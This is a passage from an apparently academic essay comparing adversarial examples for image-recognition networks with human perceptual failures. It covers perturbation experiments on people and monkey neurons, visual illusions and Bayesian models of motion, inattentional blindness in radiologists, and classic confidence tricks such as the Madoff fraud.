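The size of the perturbation cannot settle the matter either. In Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, the attack runs the other way: a program changes a picture drastically while making sure that a network keeps its correct answer. The pictures were only 32 by 32 pixels, and the largest changes averaged about 74 levels per value. A second network, serving as a rough stand-in for a human viewer, still recognised 49% of the altered pictures. When the change was random noise of exactly the same size, it recognised about 15%. Two perturbations of equal L2 size can therefore leave very different amounts of the original subject visible. (A pilot with five people confirmed that they did worse than the attacked network, but it was too small to confirm the comparison with noise.)

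Whether the viewer is wrong depends on the question. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo asked people to choose the category that best described the picture. If a program has drawn the features of a crab into it, "crab" may well be the correct answer. But the same answer is false if the question is what stood in front of the camera, as it would be for a photograph in a court case. That question is about the picture's history, which a forger can falsify, rather than what the picture now shows.

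By the second standard, people were easy to fool with altered photographs long before neural networks existed. Fooling them now takes little skill and effort. The program needed no artist and no data on how people respond to altered pictures, and it could produce a batch of 100 within five minutes on a single graphics processor. It also kept its changes within a size limit at which random changes have no effect. So there is strong evidence that small changes to many ordinary photographs can make people see something quite different. There is much weaker evidence that people are wrong to see the altered pictures that way. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo also leave open whether every photograph can be altered like this, and whether the same alterations work on everybody.

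It would help to know whether people notice the alteration and can work out what the photograph originally showed. Someone who answers "a dog that somebody has edited to look like a crab" has done both, so they have not been fooled. The experiment gave people nine animals to choose from, so they could not give this answer.

### Why more time made little difference

In the 2018 experiment, people with unlimited time mostly gave the original label. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo varied the viewing time between 100 and 800 milliseconds and found little effect.

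The later experiment followed the picture with a blank screen instead of masks, which may be part of the explanation. The brain could go on processing the picture after it disappeared, so even the 100-millisecond condition may have given people more useful time than 63 milliseconds followed by masks. If so, the later experiment did not test the very short processing times at which ordinary networks' perturbations worked best.

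The kind of perturbation probably matters too. If a perturbation adds a little misleading texture to a clear picture of a cat, a longer look gives the viewer more evidence of the cat, and the brain's feedback connections have time to use it. But viewers who look longer will see more evidence of a dog if the program has redrawn the ears and muzzle. That would explain why time did not help, and it would also mean that the picture really had become a picture of a dog.

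The range of viewing times was also narrow. People typically hold their gaze in one place for about 200 milliseconds, so 800 milliseconds allows about four fixations. That is much longer than a glimpse but far shorter than the time someone might spend examining a suspicious photograph. No one has tested whether a minute of study would restore the original answers, so researchers can't yet use the unlimited-time standard that worked for the 2018 pictures to tell which of these later answers were mistakes.

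### Sensitive neurons and correct answers

The idea of using adversarially trained networks on people came partly from recordings in monkeys. Guo and colleagues measured how much a small perturbation could change activity in the inferior temporal cortex, or IT, the last stage of the pathway that primates use to recognise objects. They recorded from 21 sites, each an electrode that picks up several neurons close together. For each site they estimated

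$$\tilde{s}(\varepsilon)=\frac{1}{\sigma}\;\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon}\big|r(x)-r(x+\delta)\big|\Big],$$

where *r*(*x*) is the site's response to picture *x*, and σ is the standard deviation of its responses to unaltered pictures. Dividing by σ puts neurons and the units of a network on the same scale.

Nobody can compute the maximum for a living neuron, so the researchers worked toward it in rounds. They fitted an adversarially trained network to the recordings, used its gradient to design a perturbation for each site, and showed the resulting images to a monkey while it looked at a dot. They then refitted the network to the new recordings and repeated the process over six days. The effect of the smallest perturbations grew 2.7-fold between the second day and the sixth. The perturbation budget stayed the same, so the improvement came entirely from better knowledge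 of the target sites.

IT sites were about ten times less sensitive than the units of an ordinary ResNet-50, but slightly more sensitive than those of two adversarially trained networks. The researchers had full access to the networks but only an approximate model of the neurons, so the real difference from the adversarially trained networks is probably larger.

A small perturbation, with an L2 change of about 4 on average, made a site respond to a picture from its least preferred category as strongly as to pictures from its favourite categories. With a change of 10, sites fired at about 310 spikes per second, compared with 216 for their favourite categories. The altered pictures usually looked nothing like the favourites. Even changes of size 1 had a measurable effect on the neurons, but people who saw the original and altered versions one after the other could tell them apart only 51% of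 the time, where guessing gives 50%.

Guo and colleagues call this an apparent paradox, because the neurons are fragile while the animal's vision seems robust. They suggest that vision may be less robust than it looks, or that some later process corrects the neurons' errors. The monkey only had to keep its eyes on the dot, so the experiment could not show whether it misidentified anything.

A simple calculation shows why a sensitive neuron need not lead to a wrong answer. Suppose the brain decides between two categories by adding up the responses of many neurons, each with a weight:

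$$d=\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,r_i$$

If a thousand neurons have equal weight, pushing one of them across its whole range moves *d* by only a thousandth of *d*'s range. To change the decision, an attacker has to use one perturbation to move many neurons at once, each in the direction its weight requires, which an attack on a single neuron is not designed to do.

Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) show how selective such an attack can be in *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*. They recorded from about ten IT sites at a time in three monkeys and tried to change the activity of chosen sites while leaving the others alone. In one example, the target site normally produced between 54 and 294 spikes per second, depending on the photograph. The altered photographs drove it to an average of 514, while the other sites stayed close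 to normal. In a wider set of tests, they tried to produce particular combinations of activity across the sites. The intended change averaged 2.7 standard deviations, about 2.6 times as large as the unintended one.

The researchers could see almost no difference between the altered photographs and the originals. They suggest that many different states of IT may correspond to the same visual experience. If they are right, a perturbation can strongly affect selected neurons without changing what the animal sees, which would explain the paradox without a special error-correcting process. But they relied on their own inspection of the pictures and measured no behaviour, so they did not test what a monkey perceives. They also recorded from only about ten sites in an area of roughly 10 million neurons.

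The attack also had to be tailored to each photograph. The researchers' model predicted that no single perturbation would have a consistent effect across photographs. To influence a person's neurons in daily life, an attacker would need to know what the person was about to see and compute the change in time, for example inside augmented-reality glasses.

Changing high-level visual activity can affect what a monkey reports. In *Model-Guided Microstimulation Steers Primate Visual Behavior* (2025), researchers used a model to choose where to electrically stimulate the visual cortex of two monkeys, and the stimulation changed what the animals perceived in a recognition task. But current from an electrode excites many neighbouring neurons together, which is much closer to changing the whole sum *d* than to changing one term in it. The missing experiment would alter a photograph, record the neurons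 and have the monkey report what it saw, all in the same session.

### How people do on images that fool a network

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) tested people on pictures from a standard robustness benchmark. The benchmark uses CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten categories such as horse, ship and frog, and its attack may change each pixel value by up to 8 levels out of 255. The researchers' best network labelled 73.71% of the 10,000 attacked test pictures correctly, a record in 2024.

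The researchers wanted to know why networks could not do better, so they trained many networks of different sizes on different amounts of data and extrapolated the trend. Accuracy under attack appeared to level off near 90%, even with unlimited computing power. They then checked whether people could recognise the 2,629 attacked pictures that their best network got wrong.

Three members of the research team labelled these pictures. Their average accuracy was 25% lower than on the unaltered versions, and each person's accuracy fell by at least 21%. To estimate human accuracy on the whole test, Bartoldson and colleagues assumed that people would correctly label all the other 7,371 pictures, which the network got right. This gives an average of 90.46%, which implies that the three raters correctly labelled about 64% of the pictures they saw.

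The 90% figure is therefore mostly an assumption. Nobody checked whether people would label the easier 7,371 pictures correctly, and people make some mistakes even on unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures because the pictures are so small. The close match with the predicted limit for networks is suggestive at best, because there were only three raters and they knew what the study was about.

The researchers counted a picture as valid if at least two of four raters (three people and the AI model GPT-4) labelled it correctly, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 pictures were invalid, meaning they no longer clearly showed the labelled object. In about 280 of these (39%), the network and most of the people made the same wrong choice. The rest did not clearly show any object. So a change of at most 8 levels can sometimes make people see a different object, at least in a picture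 so small that a whole head is only a few pixels.

Bartoldson and colleagues think the benchmark should exclude such pictures. Removing them raised the network's accuracy to 79.49% and estimated human accuracy to 96.46%. This again treats a picture that misleads most people as a flawed question rather than a human error. That is reasonable for comparing networks with human judgement, but it cannot measure how often an attacker could make people err.

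The attack targeted a network, so neither figure is people's worst-case accuracy. Bartoldson and colleagues note that their numbers do not show how people would perform under an attack aimed at people. Nobody has measured that, so "people score 90% and networks 74%" compares a network's accuracy under an attack aimed at it with people's accuracy under an attack not aimed at them.

### Images that divide robust networks

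If adversarially trained networks and people used the same features in the same way, an attack designed for such a network would work on people almost as well as one designed for people. Reznik and colleagues tested how closely these networks agree with people by looking for pictures on which robust networks disagree with each other. They used Swin-L and three other networks, all adversarially trained against changes of up to 4 levels per pixel value.

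The researchers generated new pictures instead of altering photographs. They used an image generator, a program that turns a list of numbers into a realistic-looking picture, and searched for numbers that would make two networks give confident but different labels, such as "lion" and "race car". Each search tried 22 candidates per round, adjusted towards the ones that the networks disagreed on most, and ran for at most 500 rounds. The searches covered all six pairs of networks and every combination of eight categories, and produced 1,008 pictures. Sixty people then chose between the two labels, with no time limit, and said how sure they were. Ten people judged each picture.

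Each network matched people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time on pictures designed to make it disagree with another network. A person's answer matched the majority choice of the other participants 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. The networks did no better on pictures where all ten people agreed or on answers that people marked as certain.

The average of 50% follows from the design. Whenever two networks disagree and a person has to choose one of their labels, exactly one network is right, so their scores must add up to 100%. Individual networks could still have scored far from 50%. A network that categorised pictures as people do would have won nearly all its contests. Reznik and colleagues simulated this case, and the human-like network scored 85.5% to 87.9%, but no network in the real experiment scored that high.

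Networks that were not used to make the pictures give a fairer estimate of how often networks and people agree in general. Seventeen such robust networks matched an individual person's choice 67.3% of the time on average, while two people matched each other 81.3% of the time. Networks that were more robust to attack did not match people's choices more often.

These results are compatible with the large effects that Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo found. Adversarial training controls a network's answers only close to its training photographs. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo stayed fairly close to photographs, while the generator could produce pictures far from any of them. The researchers also trained their guide networks with an L2 limit, and found that guides trained with an L∞ limit, like the networks in the later experiment, affected people much less. A network can share enough features with people to guide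 an attack usefully and still have a different boundary between two categories.

The disagreement also limits what we can learn from such attacks. Reznik and colleagues found that each network's worst failures were partly specific to it, since the same pictures caused less trouble for networks the search had not targeted. They mention neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte's suggestion that each person's visual system may also have weaknesses that other people do not share. An attack built on a network would mostly miss these weaknesses, and so would an experiment that averages over many viewers.

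## Perceptual illusions and why knowing about them does not remove them

People who design illusions start from human vision instead of a neural network, and they have found much larger errors. Two lines of equal length can look plainly unequal to nearly everyone, even after long inspection.

The visual system that makes these errors works very well on ordinary scenes. Many arrangements of objects could produce the same light at the eye, so vision has to rely on regularities that usually hold. An illusion is a picture or scene in which one of those regularities fails.

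### How two illusions work

The Müller-Lyer figure consists of two lines of equal length with short strokes at their ends. The strokes fold back to form arrowheads on one line and spread outwards on the other. The line with the spreading strokes looks longer.

In 1963 the psychologist Richard Gregory explained this as a misplaced correction for distance. A person standing ten metres away casts an image on the retina half as tall as the same person at five metres, but does not look half as tall, because the visual system corrects for distance. If two objects cast equal images and one seems farther away, that one looks larger. Spreading strokes resemble the far corner of a room, where the vertical edge meets the ceiling and floor, while arrowheads resemble the near corner of a building seen from outside. The visual system interprets the strokes as edges receding in depth, so it treats the line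 with spreading strokes as farther away and enlarges it, even though both lines lie on the same flat page.

Gregory's explanation is probably incomplete, since the illusion also appears with circles in place of the strokes, and circles look nothing like corners. *Specific visual expertise reduces susceptibility to visual illusions* (Wincza, Hartley and colleagues, 2025) discusses another possible cause of size illusions, that people cannot fully ignore an object's surroundings. In the Ebbinghaus illusion, a circle with small circles around it looks bigger than an equal circle with large ones around it. Without surrounding circles, people can detect a 2% difference in size between two circles. The University of Central Lancashire's *The experts that can outsmart optical illusions* shows an example in which the circle that looks bigger is 10% smaller.

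In Adelson's (1995) checker shadow illusion, a cylinder casts a shadow across a board of light and dark tiles. Tile A is a dark tile outside the shadow, and tile B is a light tile inside it. B looks much lighter than A, although both are exactly the same grey.

The amount of light that a surface sends to the eye is the product of the light falling on it and the proportion it reflects:

$$\text{light reaching the eye}=\text{light falling on the surface}\times\text{reflectance}$$

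Suppose that a dark tile reflects 20% of the light and a light tile 60%, and that the shadow cuts the light from 100 units to 33.3. The dark tile outside the shadow sends 100 × 0.2 = 20 units to the eye, and the light tile inside it sends 33.3 × 0.6, or about 20. The eye receives only the product of lighting and reflectance, but a person usually needs to know the reflectance, which distinguishes coal in the sun from paper in the shade. The visual system recovers it by allowing for the lighting, which is called lightness constancy. With a real board and cylinder, the viewer would be right to see B as the lighter tile. The visual system treats a soft-edged dark area beside an object as a shadow, but the picture contains only grey ink or pixels.

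Researchers disagree about how the visual system does this. The nineteenth-century physicist Hermann von Helmholtz thought that it unconsciously infers the lighting and discounts it. *Adelson's Checker-Shadow Illusion*, an entry in the Illusions Index, points out that no experiment can test directly for unconscious inferences. It also describes a simpler mechanism, in which cells in the retina respond to the contrast between a spot and its surroundings. Tile B has darker neighbours and tile A has lighter ones, so contrast alone would make B look lighter. Contrast cannot fully explain lightness, because depth cues can change how light a surface looks while the light reaching the eye stays almost the same.

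*A Unified Account of Lightness Illusions via Edge-Based Reconstruction of Natural Images* (2026) offers an alternative to Helmholtz's theory. It describes neural networks trained to reconstruct natural photographs from edge information alone. The networks reproduced many lightness illusions, although they had no built-in reasoning about light sources or three-dimensional scenes. If human vision works similarly, it may not need to identify shadows. But the illusions would still be a by-product of a method that works on natural images.

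### A best guess about speed

*Motion illusions as optimal percepts* (Weiss, Simoncelli and Adelson, 2002) turned Helmholtz's idea of a best guess into a mathematical model of how people see motion. The model assumes that the eye's measurements contain random error (noise) and that slow motion is more common than fast motion. It uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each possible speed from the new evidence and from how probable that speed was beforehand (the prior).

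The simplest case is a pattern of stripes drifting sideways. Let *m* be the measured speed and σₘ the standard deviation of the noise. The prior is a bell curve centred on zero, with standard deviation σₚ. The best estimate is then the average of the measurement and the prior's centre, each weighted by its precision, which is one divided by its variance:

$$v^{*}=\frac{m/\sigma_m^2+0/\sigma_p^2}{1/\sigma_m^2+1/\sigma_p^2}=m\cdot\frac{\sigma_p^2}{\sigma_p^2+\sigma_m^2}$$

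The estimate is always closer to zero than the measurement, by an amount that depends on the noise. Vision detects motion from changes in brightness. Faint stripes produce smaller changes, so the same noise obscures them more. In this model, halving the contrast between the light and dark stripes doubles σₘ.

Take stripes that really move at 10 degrees of visual angle per second, a prior with a standard deviation of 10, and noise with a standard deviation of 2.5 at full contrast. (These numbers are only for illustration.)

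| Contrast | Noise (σₘ) | Weight on the measurement | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 2.5 | 94% | 9.4 |
| Half | 5 | 80% | 8.0 |
| A quarter | 10 | 50% | 5.0 |

The stripes move at the same speed in every row, but the faintest ones seem to move about half as fast as the clearest. People make the same kind of error when they compare two moving patterns of stripes, consistently judging the fainter one to be slower. Weiss and colleagues mention that this may be why drivers tend to speed up in fog.

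The same assumptions explain some errors about direction. A long straight edge gives evidence only of motion at right angles to itself, because sliding it along its own length changes nothing in the middle. The visual system therefore has to combine several edges to work out a shape's direction. When a thin rhombus moves horizontally, people see its direction correctly if it is clear, but see it move diagonally if it is faint. A fat rhombus appears to move horizontally in both cases. The sides of the thin rhombus are nearly parallel and give almost the same evidence, so many velocities remain possible. When the rhombus is also faint, the prior favours a slower velocity, which is diagonal.

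Weiss and colleagues showed three people faint rhombuses ranging from thin to fat, and the model closely fitted the directions the participants reported. The model's only adjustable number is the ratio of the noise to the width of the prior, and the pattern of errors stayed the same when the researchers varied it a hundredfold. The model also reproduced the general pattern of results from six earlier sets of experiments.

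Weiss and colleagues had no direct evidence that slow motion is more common, or that the noise has the form they assumed. They adjusted the model's free parameter by hand for each experiment. The simple model did not exactly match how perceived speed changes with contrast, though a version that used each viewer's perceived contrast did better. The researchers conclude that many motion illusions come from a strategy that is "optimal under reasonable assumptions". Geisler, in a commentary in the same journal issue, contrasts this with the usual view that such illusions are errors of an imprecise mechanism. The model gives good reason to think the errors are systematic, but weaker reason to think human vision is optimal.

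### Best on average, wrong on chosen inputs

Even an optimal estimator would make errors that someone could exploit. In the example with a quarter of the contrast, the best estimate is half the measurement. If speeds follow the prior, this rule has an average squared error of 50, the lowest any rule can achieve. Trusting the measurement completely would give 100.

For a particular true speed *v*, though, the expected squared error of the halving rule is

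$$\Big(\frac{v}{2}\Big)^2+25.$$

The first term comes from halving the speed, and the 25 is the remaining noise. The error is about 31 at 5 degrees per second, 50 at 10, and 250 at 30. Trusting the measurement would give an error of 100 at every speed, so it is the better rule above about 17 degrees per second. Only about 8% of motions are that fast under the prior, so the halving rule still has a lower average error.

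An attacker who controls a display can choose speeds that rarely occur in nature. If they show a faint object moving at 30 degrees per second, a viewer who follows the halving rule will see it moving at about 15. The error grows without limit as the speed increases. In this example, the rule with the lowest average error therefore has a larger worst-case error than a cruder rule. A more intelligent designer who wanted the lowest average error would still choose the rule that an attacker can exploit.

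Better evidence would reduce the error under either rule, and raising the contrast provides it directly. Weiss and colleagues also suggest that if they extended the model to collect evidence over time, a longer look would have a similar effect.

### Seeing and believing

In the 1950s many psychologists thought that beliefs and desires shape perception at every level. They cited Jerome Bruner's work, and experiments in which hungry people were more likely to see food and poor children judged coins to be larger than richer children did. If beliefs did shape perception at every level, learning that two lines are equal should make them look equal.

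The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued in 1983 that perception depends on specialised systems, or modules, which have little access to what a person believes. Building on his work, the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn made a narrower claim in *Is Vision Continuous with Cognition* (1999). He argued that "early vision", the part of vision that works out surfaces and three-dimensional shapes, is cognitively impenetrable, meaning that beliefs, expectations and goals cannot change what it computes. Someone who has measured the two equal lines in the Müller-Lyer figure still sees them as unequal. Someone who has built an Ames room, whose distorted shape makes one person look far larger than another, still sees the illusion.

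In Pylyshyn's account, knowledge can influence perception at two points. Before early vision, a person can direct attention to particular places or features. Afterwards, the person uses memory and beliefs to identify what is there. Early vision also has built-in assumptions about the world, which a person cannot revise as they would a belief. A preference for slow motion would be one such assumption, so a viewer who knows how fast the faint stripes are moving cannot use that knowledge to correct how fast they appear to move.

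Two replies from the same year challenge this theory. Moore (1999) objects in *Cognitive impenetrability of early vision does not imply cognitive impenetrability of perception* that early vision is at best one component of perception, so beliefs could still affect perception as a whole even if they can't affect early vision. Dresp-Langley (1999) argues that nobody can test the central claim, because researchers have to infer what happens in early vision from responses that come after it. Both criticisms concern the explanation, not the observation that the lines still look unequal after someone has measured them.

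People cannot correct what they see by learning the facts, because seeing is separate from believing. This separation may also protect them, since a liar cannot make a line look longer just by saying that it is.

People can still correct what they believe by laying a ruler along the lines, covering the checkerboard with a card that has two holes in it, or looking at the speedometer in fog. In Pylyshyn's words, seeing is not the same as believing, so a viewer who measures can act correctly while the figure still looks misleading. But this requires an instrument, enough time and some reason to suspect an error, and people who have never heard of the checker shadow have no reason to cover the rest of the board.

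### What training changes

Practice might help people resist illusions when an explanation does not. Wincza and colleagues tested 44 radiologists, trainee radiologists and radiographers who report on scans, with an average of 12 years' experience. The control group was 107 students, mainly of psychology, medicine and radiography. Participants saw two shapes and picked the larger or longer one. On 20 trials for each illusion, the surroundings or orientation made the smaller shape look larger, and the true difference varied between trials. The researchers told participants to answer from their first impression and not try to "see through" the illusions.

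Besides the Ebbinghaus and Müller-Lyer figures, the test included the Ponzo illusion, in which converging lines make the upper of two equal bars look longer. It also included Shepard's tabletops, in which two identical parallelograms look different because one is upright and the other lies on its side.

| Illusion | Experts correct | Controls correct |
|---|---|---|
| Ebbinghaus | 49% | 29% |
| Ponzo | 61% | 52% |
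| Müller-Lyer, true difference 28–36% | 96% | 87% |
| Müller-Lyer, true difference 4–20% | no reliable difference | no reliable difference |
| Shepard's tabletops | no reliable difference | no reliable difference |

The controls correctly picked the larger circle in the Ebbinghaus figure on only 29% of trials. Guessing would give 50%, so the figure strongly misled them. It misled the experts less, but they were still right on only 49% of trials. Both groups did better when the circles differed more in size, so the experts were probably wrong on most trials with small differences and right on most trials with large ones.

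Wincza and colleagues suggest that experts learn to concentrate on the relevant part of an image and ignore the rest. This would explain why they had no advantage with Shepard's tabletops, which have no misleading surroundings. Radiologists also get practice with feedback, since they may judge by eye that a blood vessel is too wide and then immediately measure it with calipers in the imaging software. If attention is the explanation, the result fits Pylyshyn's theory, because attention is one of the two points at which the theory allows knowledge to affect what people see.

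It is less clear that training caused the difference. The experts were on average 36 years old and the controls 22 or 23, although age did not predict accuracy. Half of the experts were women, compared with 65% of the controls, and men did better on the Ebbinghaus and Ponzo figures. Neither years of experience nor the number of images viewed per day predicted the experts' accuracy, though one would expect them to if practice were responsible. Wincza and colleagues argue that the career does not simply attract people with better vision, since radiography students did no better than psychology students. But they compared only 12 students from each group, too few to rule out a moderate difference. They also excluded 46 people who failed the check trials, about a quarter of the experts and a slightly smaller share of the controls. A stronger study would test the same people before and after training.

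### Missing what is in plain sight

Even without an illusion, people focused on a task, including experts, can miss something unexpected but fully visible. This is called inattentional blindness. In a 1999 experiment by Daniel Simons and Christopher Chabris, about half the viewers who were counting passes in a ball game failed to notice a person in a gorilla suit walking through the players.

In *The invisible gorilla strikes again*, Drew, Vo and Wolfe (2013) tested whether experts also miss things they aren't looking for. They asked 24 radiologists to search lung scans for nodules, small lumps that can be a sign of cancer. The last scan also contained a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of the average nodule. Twenty of the 24 radiologists (83%) did not see it. Eye tracking showed that most of those who missed it had looked directly at it.

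The radiologists still did better than untrained volunteers, who found far fewer nodules and never noticed the gorilla. The Association for Psychological Science's *The (Really Scary) Invisible Gorilla* attributes this to experts having some attention to spare on a familiar task. However, only four radiologists noticed the gorilla, so their advantage in noticing it is uncertain. Experts also don't have this advantage in every profession. In Robson and Tangen's *The invisible 800-pound gorilla* (2023), people compared fingerprints, one of which contained a hidden gorilla. Professional analysts were more likely than novices to miss the gorilla when it was large.

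Robson and Tangen do not consider this a flaw, because the gorilla was largely irrelevant to the comparison and experts are good at filtering out irrelevant information. But this filtering can also exclude things that matter. The review *Inattentional blindness in medicine* found five papers on radiology, and in some the unexpected object was medically important, such as a large breast mass. *The Dynamic and Fragile Nature of Eyewitness Memory Formation* describes an experiment in which people looked at photographs of roads for 1.5 seconds and judged whether it was safe to drive. One in ten did not report a child running towards the road, although they were looking for hazards.

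A warning can help with inattentional blindness in a way that it can't with an illusion. Someone who knows there is a gorilla in the scan can look for it and find it, whereas someone who knows the lines are equal still sees them as unequal. But the warning has to identify what to look for, and a radiologist can't search every scan for every possible object. Ignoring the surroundings may help experts judge the size of a circle, but the same habit could also make them miss an unexpected object. Nobody has tested the same experts on both tasks, so this connection is a guess. If it is right, someone could use knowledge of what an expert has learned to ignore to decide where to hide an object.

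### Whether illusions are adversarial inputs

Illusions need specially drawn figures, which is why Wichmann and Geirhos refuse to call them adversarial examples. Illusions also limit an attacker to a narrow range of errors. The Müller-Lyer strokes can make a line look longer but can't make it look like a different object. In other ways, illusions are more powerful than the perturbations that shifted people's choices by a few percentage points. A single figure works on most viewers, even when they can look for as long as they like and know how it works.

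Some illusions have no attacker. Fog makes other cars look slower, but it is not an adversarial input because nobody creates it to deceive drivers, even though it can do more harm than a textbook illusion. If someone lowered the contrast of a display to make an object look slower, the viewer would make the same error, but the display would be an adversarial input.

Viewers of the checker shadow arguably make no error. Adelson wrote that it "demonstrates the success rather than the failure of the visual system". Bach, in *Adelson's Checker-shadow illusion*, says that viewers who are asked which tile is brighter sensibly judge the tile's material rather than the light coming from it. They are right about the board in the picture, where B is a light tile, and wrong only if the question is about the ink, as it would be for a printer trying to match the two greys. This defence does not work for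 the other illusions. Someone who says that one Müller-Lyer line is longer is wrong about the lines themselves, and drivers in fog can misjudge their actual speed.

Adelson's remark is compatible with calling even the checker-shadow picture an adversarial input. The method that correctly identifies a white tile in the shade also misleads the printer. A light meter is not subject to this illusion because it gives the same reading for both tiles, but for the same reason it cannot distinguish white paper in the shade from black paper in the sun.

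## Con artistry and social engineering against experts

People who suspect a visual illusion can check the lines with a ruler. Victims of con artists could often check the facts too, sometimes with one phone call, so much of a con artist's work is giving them no reason to. Unlike someone who draws an illusion, a con artist can also talk to the victim, watch the reaction and choose what to do next.

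### How a confidence trick works

Most confidence tricks go through similar stages. The con artist selects a victim, gains their trust, limits their time or attention, and gets them to make a small commitment before taking anything from them.

Stajano and Wilson (2011), in *Understanding Scam Victims*, describe a short trick that has all of these stages. A woman with a $5 ring goes into a pub and makes friends with the barman. She acts rich and lets him overhear that it is a diamond ring worth $3,500. After she leaves, two accomplices come in, posing as ordinary customers. She then phones the barman, very upset, to say she has lost the ring. One accomplice "finds" it but won't hand it over without a reward. The woman offers $200 over the phone, and the barman tells the finder the reward is $20. They haggle, the barman pays $50 of his own money for the ring, and the woman never calls back.

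The barman's lie about the reward is the small commitment. The con artists also learn from it that he hopes to make a profit. In the experiments with altered photographs, a program finished each picture before any participant saw it, so the participant's answer could not change the attack. The con artists get feedback from their target. If he seems suspicious, they can leave, having lost very little, and try another pub.

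Knowing how a trick works can even make people more vulnerable to it. In the street game called Monte, a dealer shuffles three cards face down and players bet on which one is the winner. Many people know that the dealer can secretly switch two cards and think this lets them beat the game, but Stajano and Wilson explain that the switch is the least important part. The other players are accomplices, and if the victim bets on the right card, one of them places a higher bet, which the dealer accepts instead. Sometimes an accomplice bends a corner of the winning card while the dealer is looking away, apparently to help the victim. The dealer can move the bend to a losing card, and people have lost thousands of dollars betting on it.

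### The habits that scams exploit

Frank Stajano is a computer security researcher, and Paul Wilson is a conjuror who specialises in cheating. Wilson and his colleagues on the BBC television series *The Real Hustle* carried out hundreds of scams on unsuspecting people in front of hidden cameras, then explained what had happened and returned the money. From these scams, Stajano and Wilson extracted seven principles. Each of them depends on a habit that usually serves people well:

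| Principle | Useful habit | How a scam exploits it |
|---|---|---|
| Distraction | Concentrating on the task at hand | Job applicants think about the job and do not ask whether the recruitment agency is real |
| Social compliance | Obeying people in authority | A jeweller hands a necklace to fake police officers as "evidence" |
| Herd | Treating other people's choices as a sign of what is safe | Accomplices at the card table appear to be winning |
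| Dishonesty | Staying out of trouble | A victim who agreed to move illegal money is afraid to call the police |
| Kindness | Helping strangers | While a couple change a stranger's tyre, she drives away in their car |
| Need and greed | Looking for ways to get what one needs | Someone close to bankruptcy believes an offer of millions from abroad |
| Time | Using a quick rule when there is no time to think | A bank customer types in a password at once for fear of losing the account |

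A person who gave up these habits and refused to believe any police officer, friend or bank would avoid many scams but struggle to live a normal life. The habits resemble the visual system's bias toward perceiving slow motion, which minimizes average error but can cause large errors when someone chooses a speed to exploit it.

Some professional training strengthens a habit that an attacker can use. Stajano and Wilson cite Kevin Mitnick, a hacker turned author, who described impersonating a policeman in a call to a law-enforcement agency. He knew the jargon and procedures, and a clerk looked up confidential records for him. Mitnick thought the police and the military were easier to deceive this way than other people, because they have learned to respect rank. The evidence for this is mainly his own account of his successes.

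Stajano and Wilson advise designers to expect these habits instead of blaming users for them. For time pressure, they give the example of soldiers at a checkpoint, who follow a fixed procedure for challenging strangers so that they carry out checks they might otherwise skip in a hurry. By contrast, a bank's security department often tells customers never to click on links in emails, and its marketing department then sends them emails with links to click.

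Stajano and Wilson acknowledge that their material began as a television show, not a controlled experiment, and that the exact list of principles does not matter much. The psychologist Robert Cialdini arrived at an overlapping list through undercover research among salespeople, as did Stephen Lea's group by studying postal scams and interviewing victims. The agreement between three such different methods is good reason to believe that scams exploit these habits, but it doesn't measure how often people with the same habits refuse.

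### The psychologist who invested with Madoff

Stephen Greenspan, a psychologist at the University of Colorado, wrote *Annals of Gullibility*, a book about why people fall for deceptions, including financial ones. Two days after it appeared, he discovered that Bernard Madoff's fraud had cost him a third of his retirement savings, according to Quartz's *The person who's best at lying to you is you*.

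Madoff was a respected fund manager who ran a Ponzi scheme, using newer investors' money to pay those who wanted to withdraw theirs. He admitted defrauding people of at least $50 billion. The scheme collapsed in late 2008, when the financial crisis led investors to withdraw more money than he could pay.

In *Fooled by Ponzi (and Madoff)*, Greenspan describes how he came to invest. While visiting his sister in Florida, he met a friend of hers, a financial adviser who could sign people up for a $3 billion fund. The adviser said he had put all his own money into it and had refinanced his house to invest more. Greenspan liked and trusted him, and later met many of his sister's friends who had done well in the fund for several years. The fund belonged to a reputable company owned by a large insurer, and Madoff managed all its assets. Greenspan isn't sure anyone mentioned Madoff's name to him,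 and he would not have recognised it, although Quartz describes Madoff as his financial adviser.

Greenspan knew how Ponzi schemes work, and he knew the economist Robert Shiller's explanation of why they spread: people who see others making money treat it as stronger evidence than any argument against the investment. But Madoff's scheme lacked the best-known warning sign, an absurdly high return. In 1920 Charles Ponzi promised 50% in 45 days, which with reinvestment would multiply an investor's money about 27 times in a year. Madoff paid between 8 and 14% a year, according to Scientific American. Greenspan wanted a safe, steady investment, and the modest return made this look like one. He remarks that practically all of Madoff's investors would have laughed at an email about a Nigerian inheritance.

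Skill at detecting lies would not have helped Greenspan either, because the people who told him the false story were sincere. Madoff had already deceived them. The adviser believed the story enough to risk his own house on it, and the friends had no reason to doubt their good results.

A friend in Colorado who understood finance warned Greenspan against the investment, but Greenspan put this down to the friend's habitual cynicism. Greenspan now gives four reasons for his mistake. The situation put social pressure on him. He knew little about finance and was too lazy to learn. He is a trusting person who dislikes saying no, especially to a salesman who has given him an hour or two. And the prospect of a secure retirement excited him. These explanations are plausible, but he chose them after he knew the outcome, and four such broad factors could account for almost any bad decision. Greenspan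 thinks nobody can predict when a person will behave gullibly.

Greenspan understood gullibility but, by his own description, was profoundly ignorant of finance. His rule was to find people who knew more than he did and follow their advice, which had worked before. His case is good evidence that a general knowledge of deception does not protect someone who has to rely on others for the facts. It is weaker evidence about experts in their own field, but Madoff also deceived the executives who ran the funds, which Greenspan finds more puzzling. He partly explains this by saying that Madoff kept his methods secret and that the executives were doing too well to want to look closely.

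Greenspan had not invested everything with Madoff, and he believes that being sceptical meant keeping a safety net, not necessarily avoiding Madoff. A safety net protects investors even when their judgement fails.

### Conjurors in the laboratory

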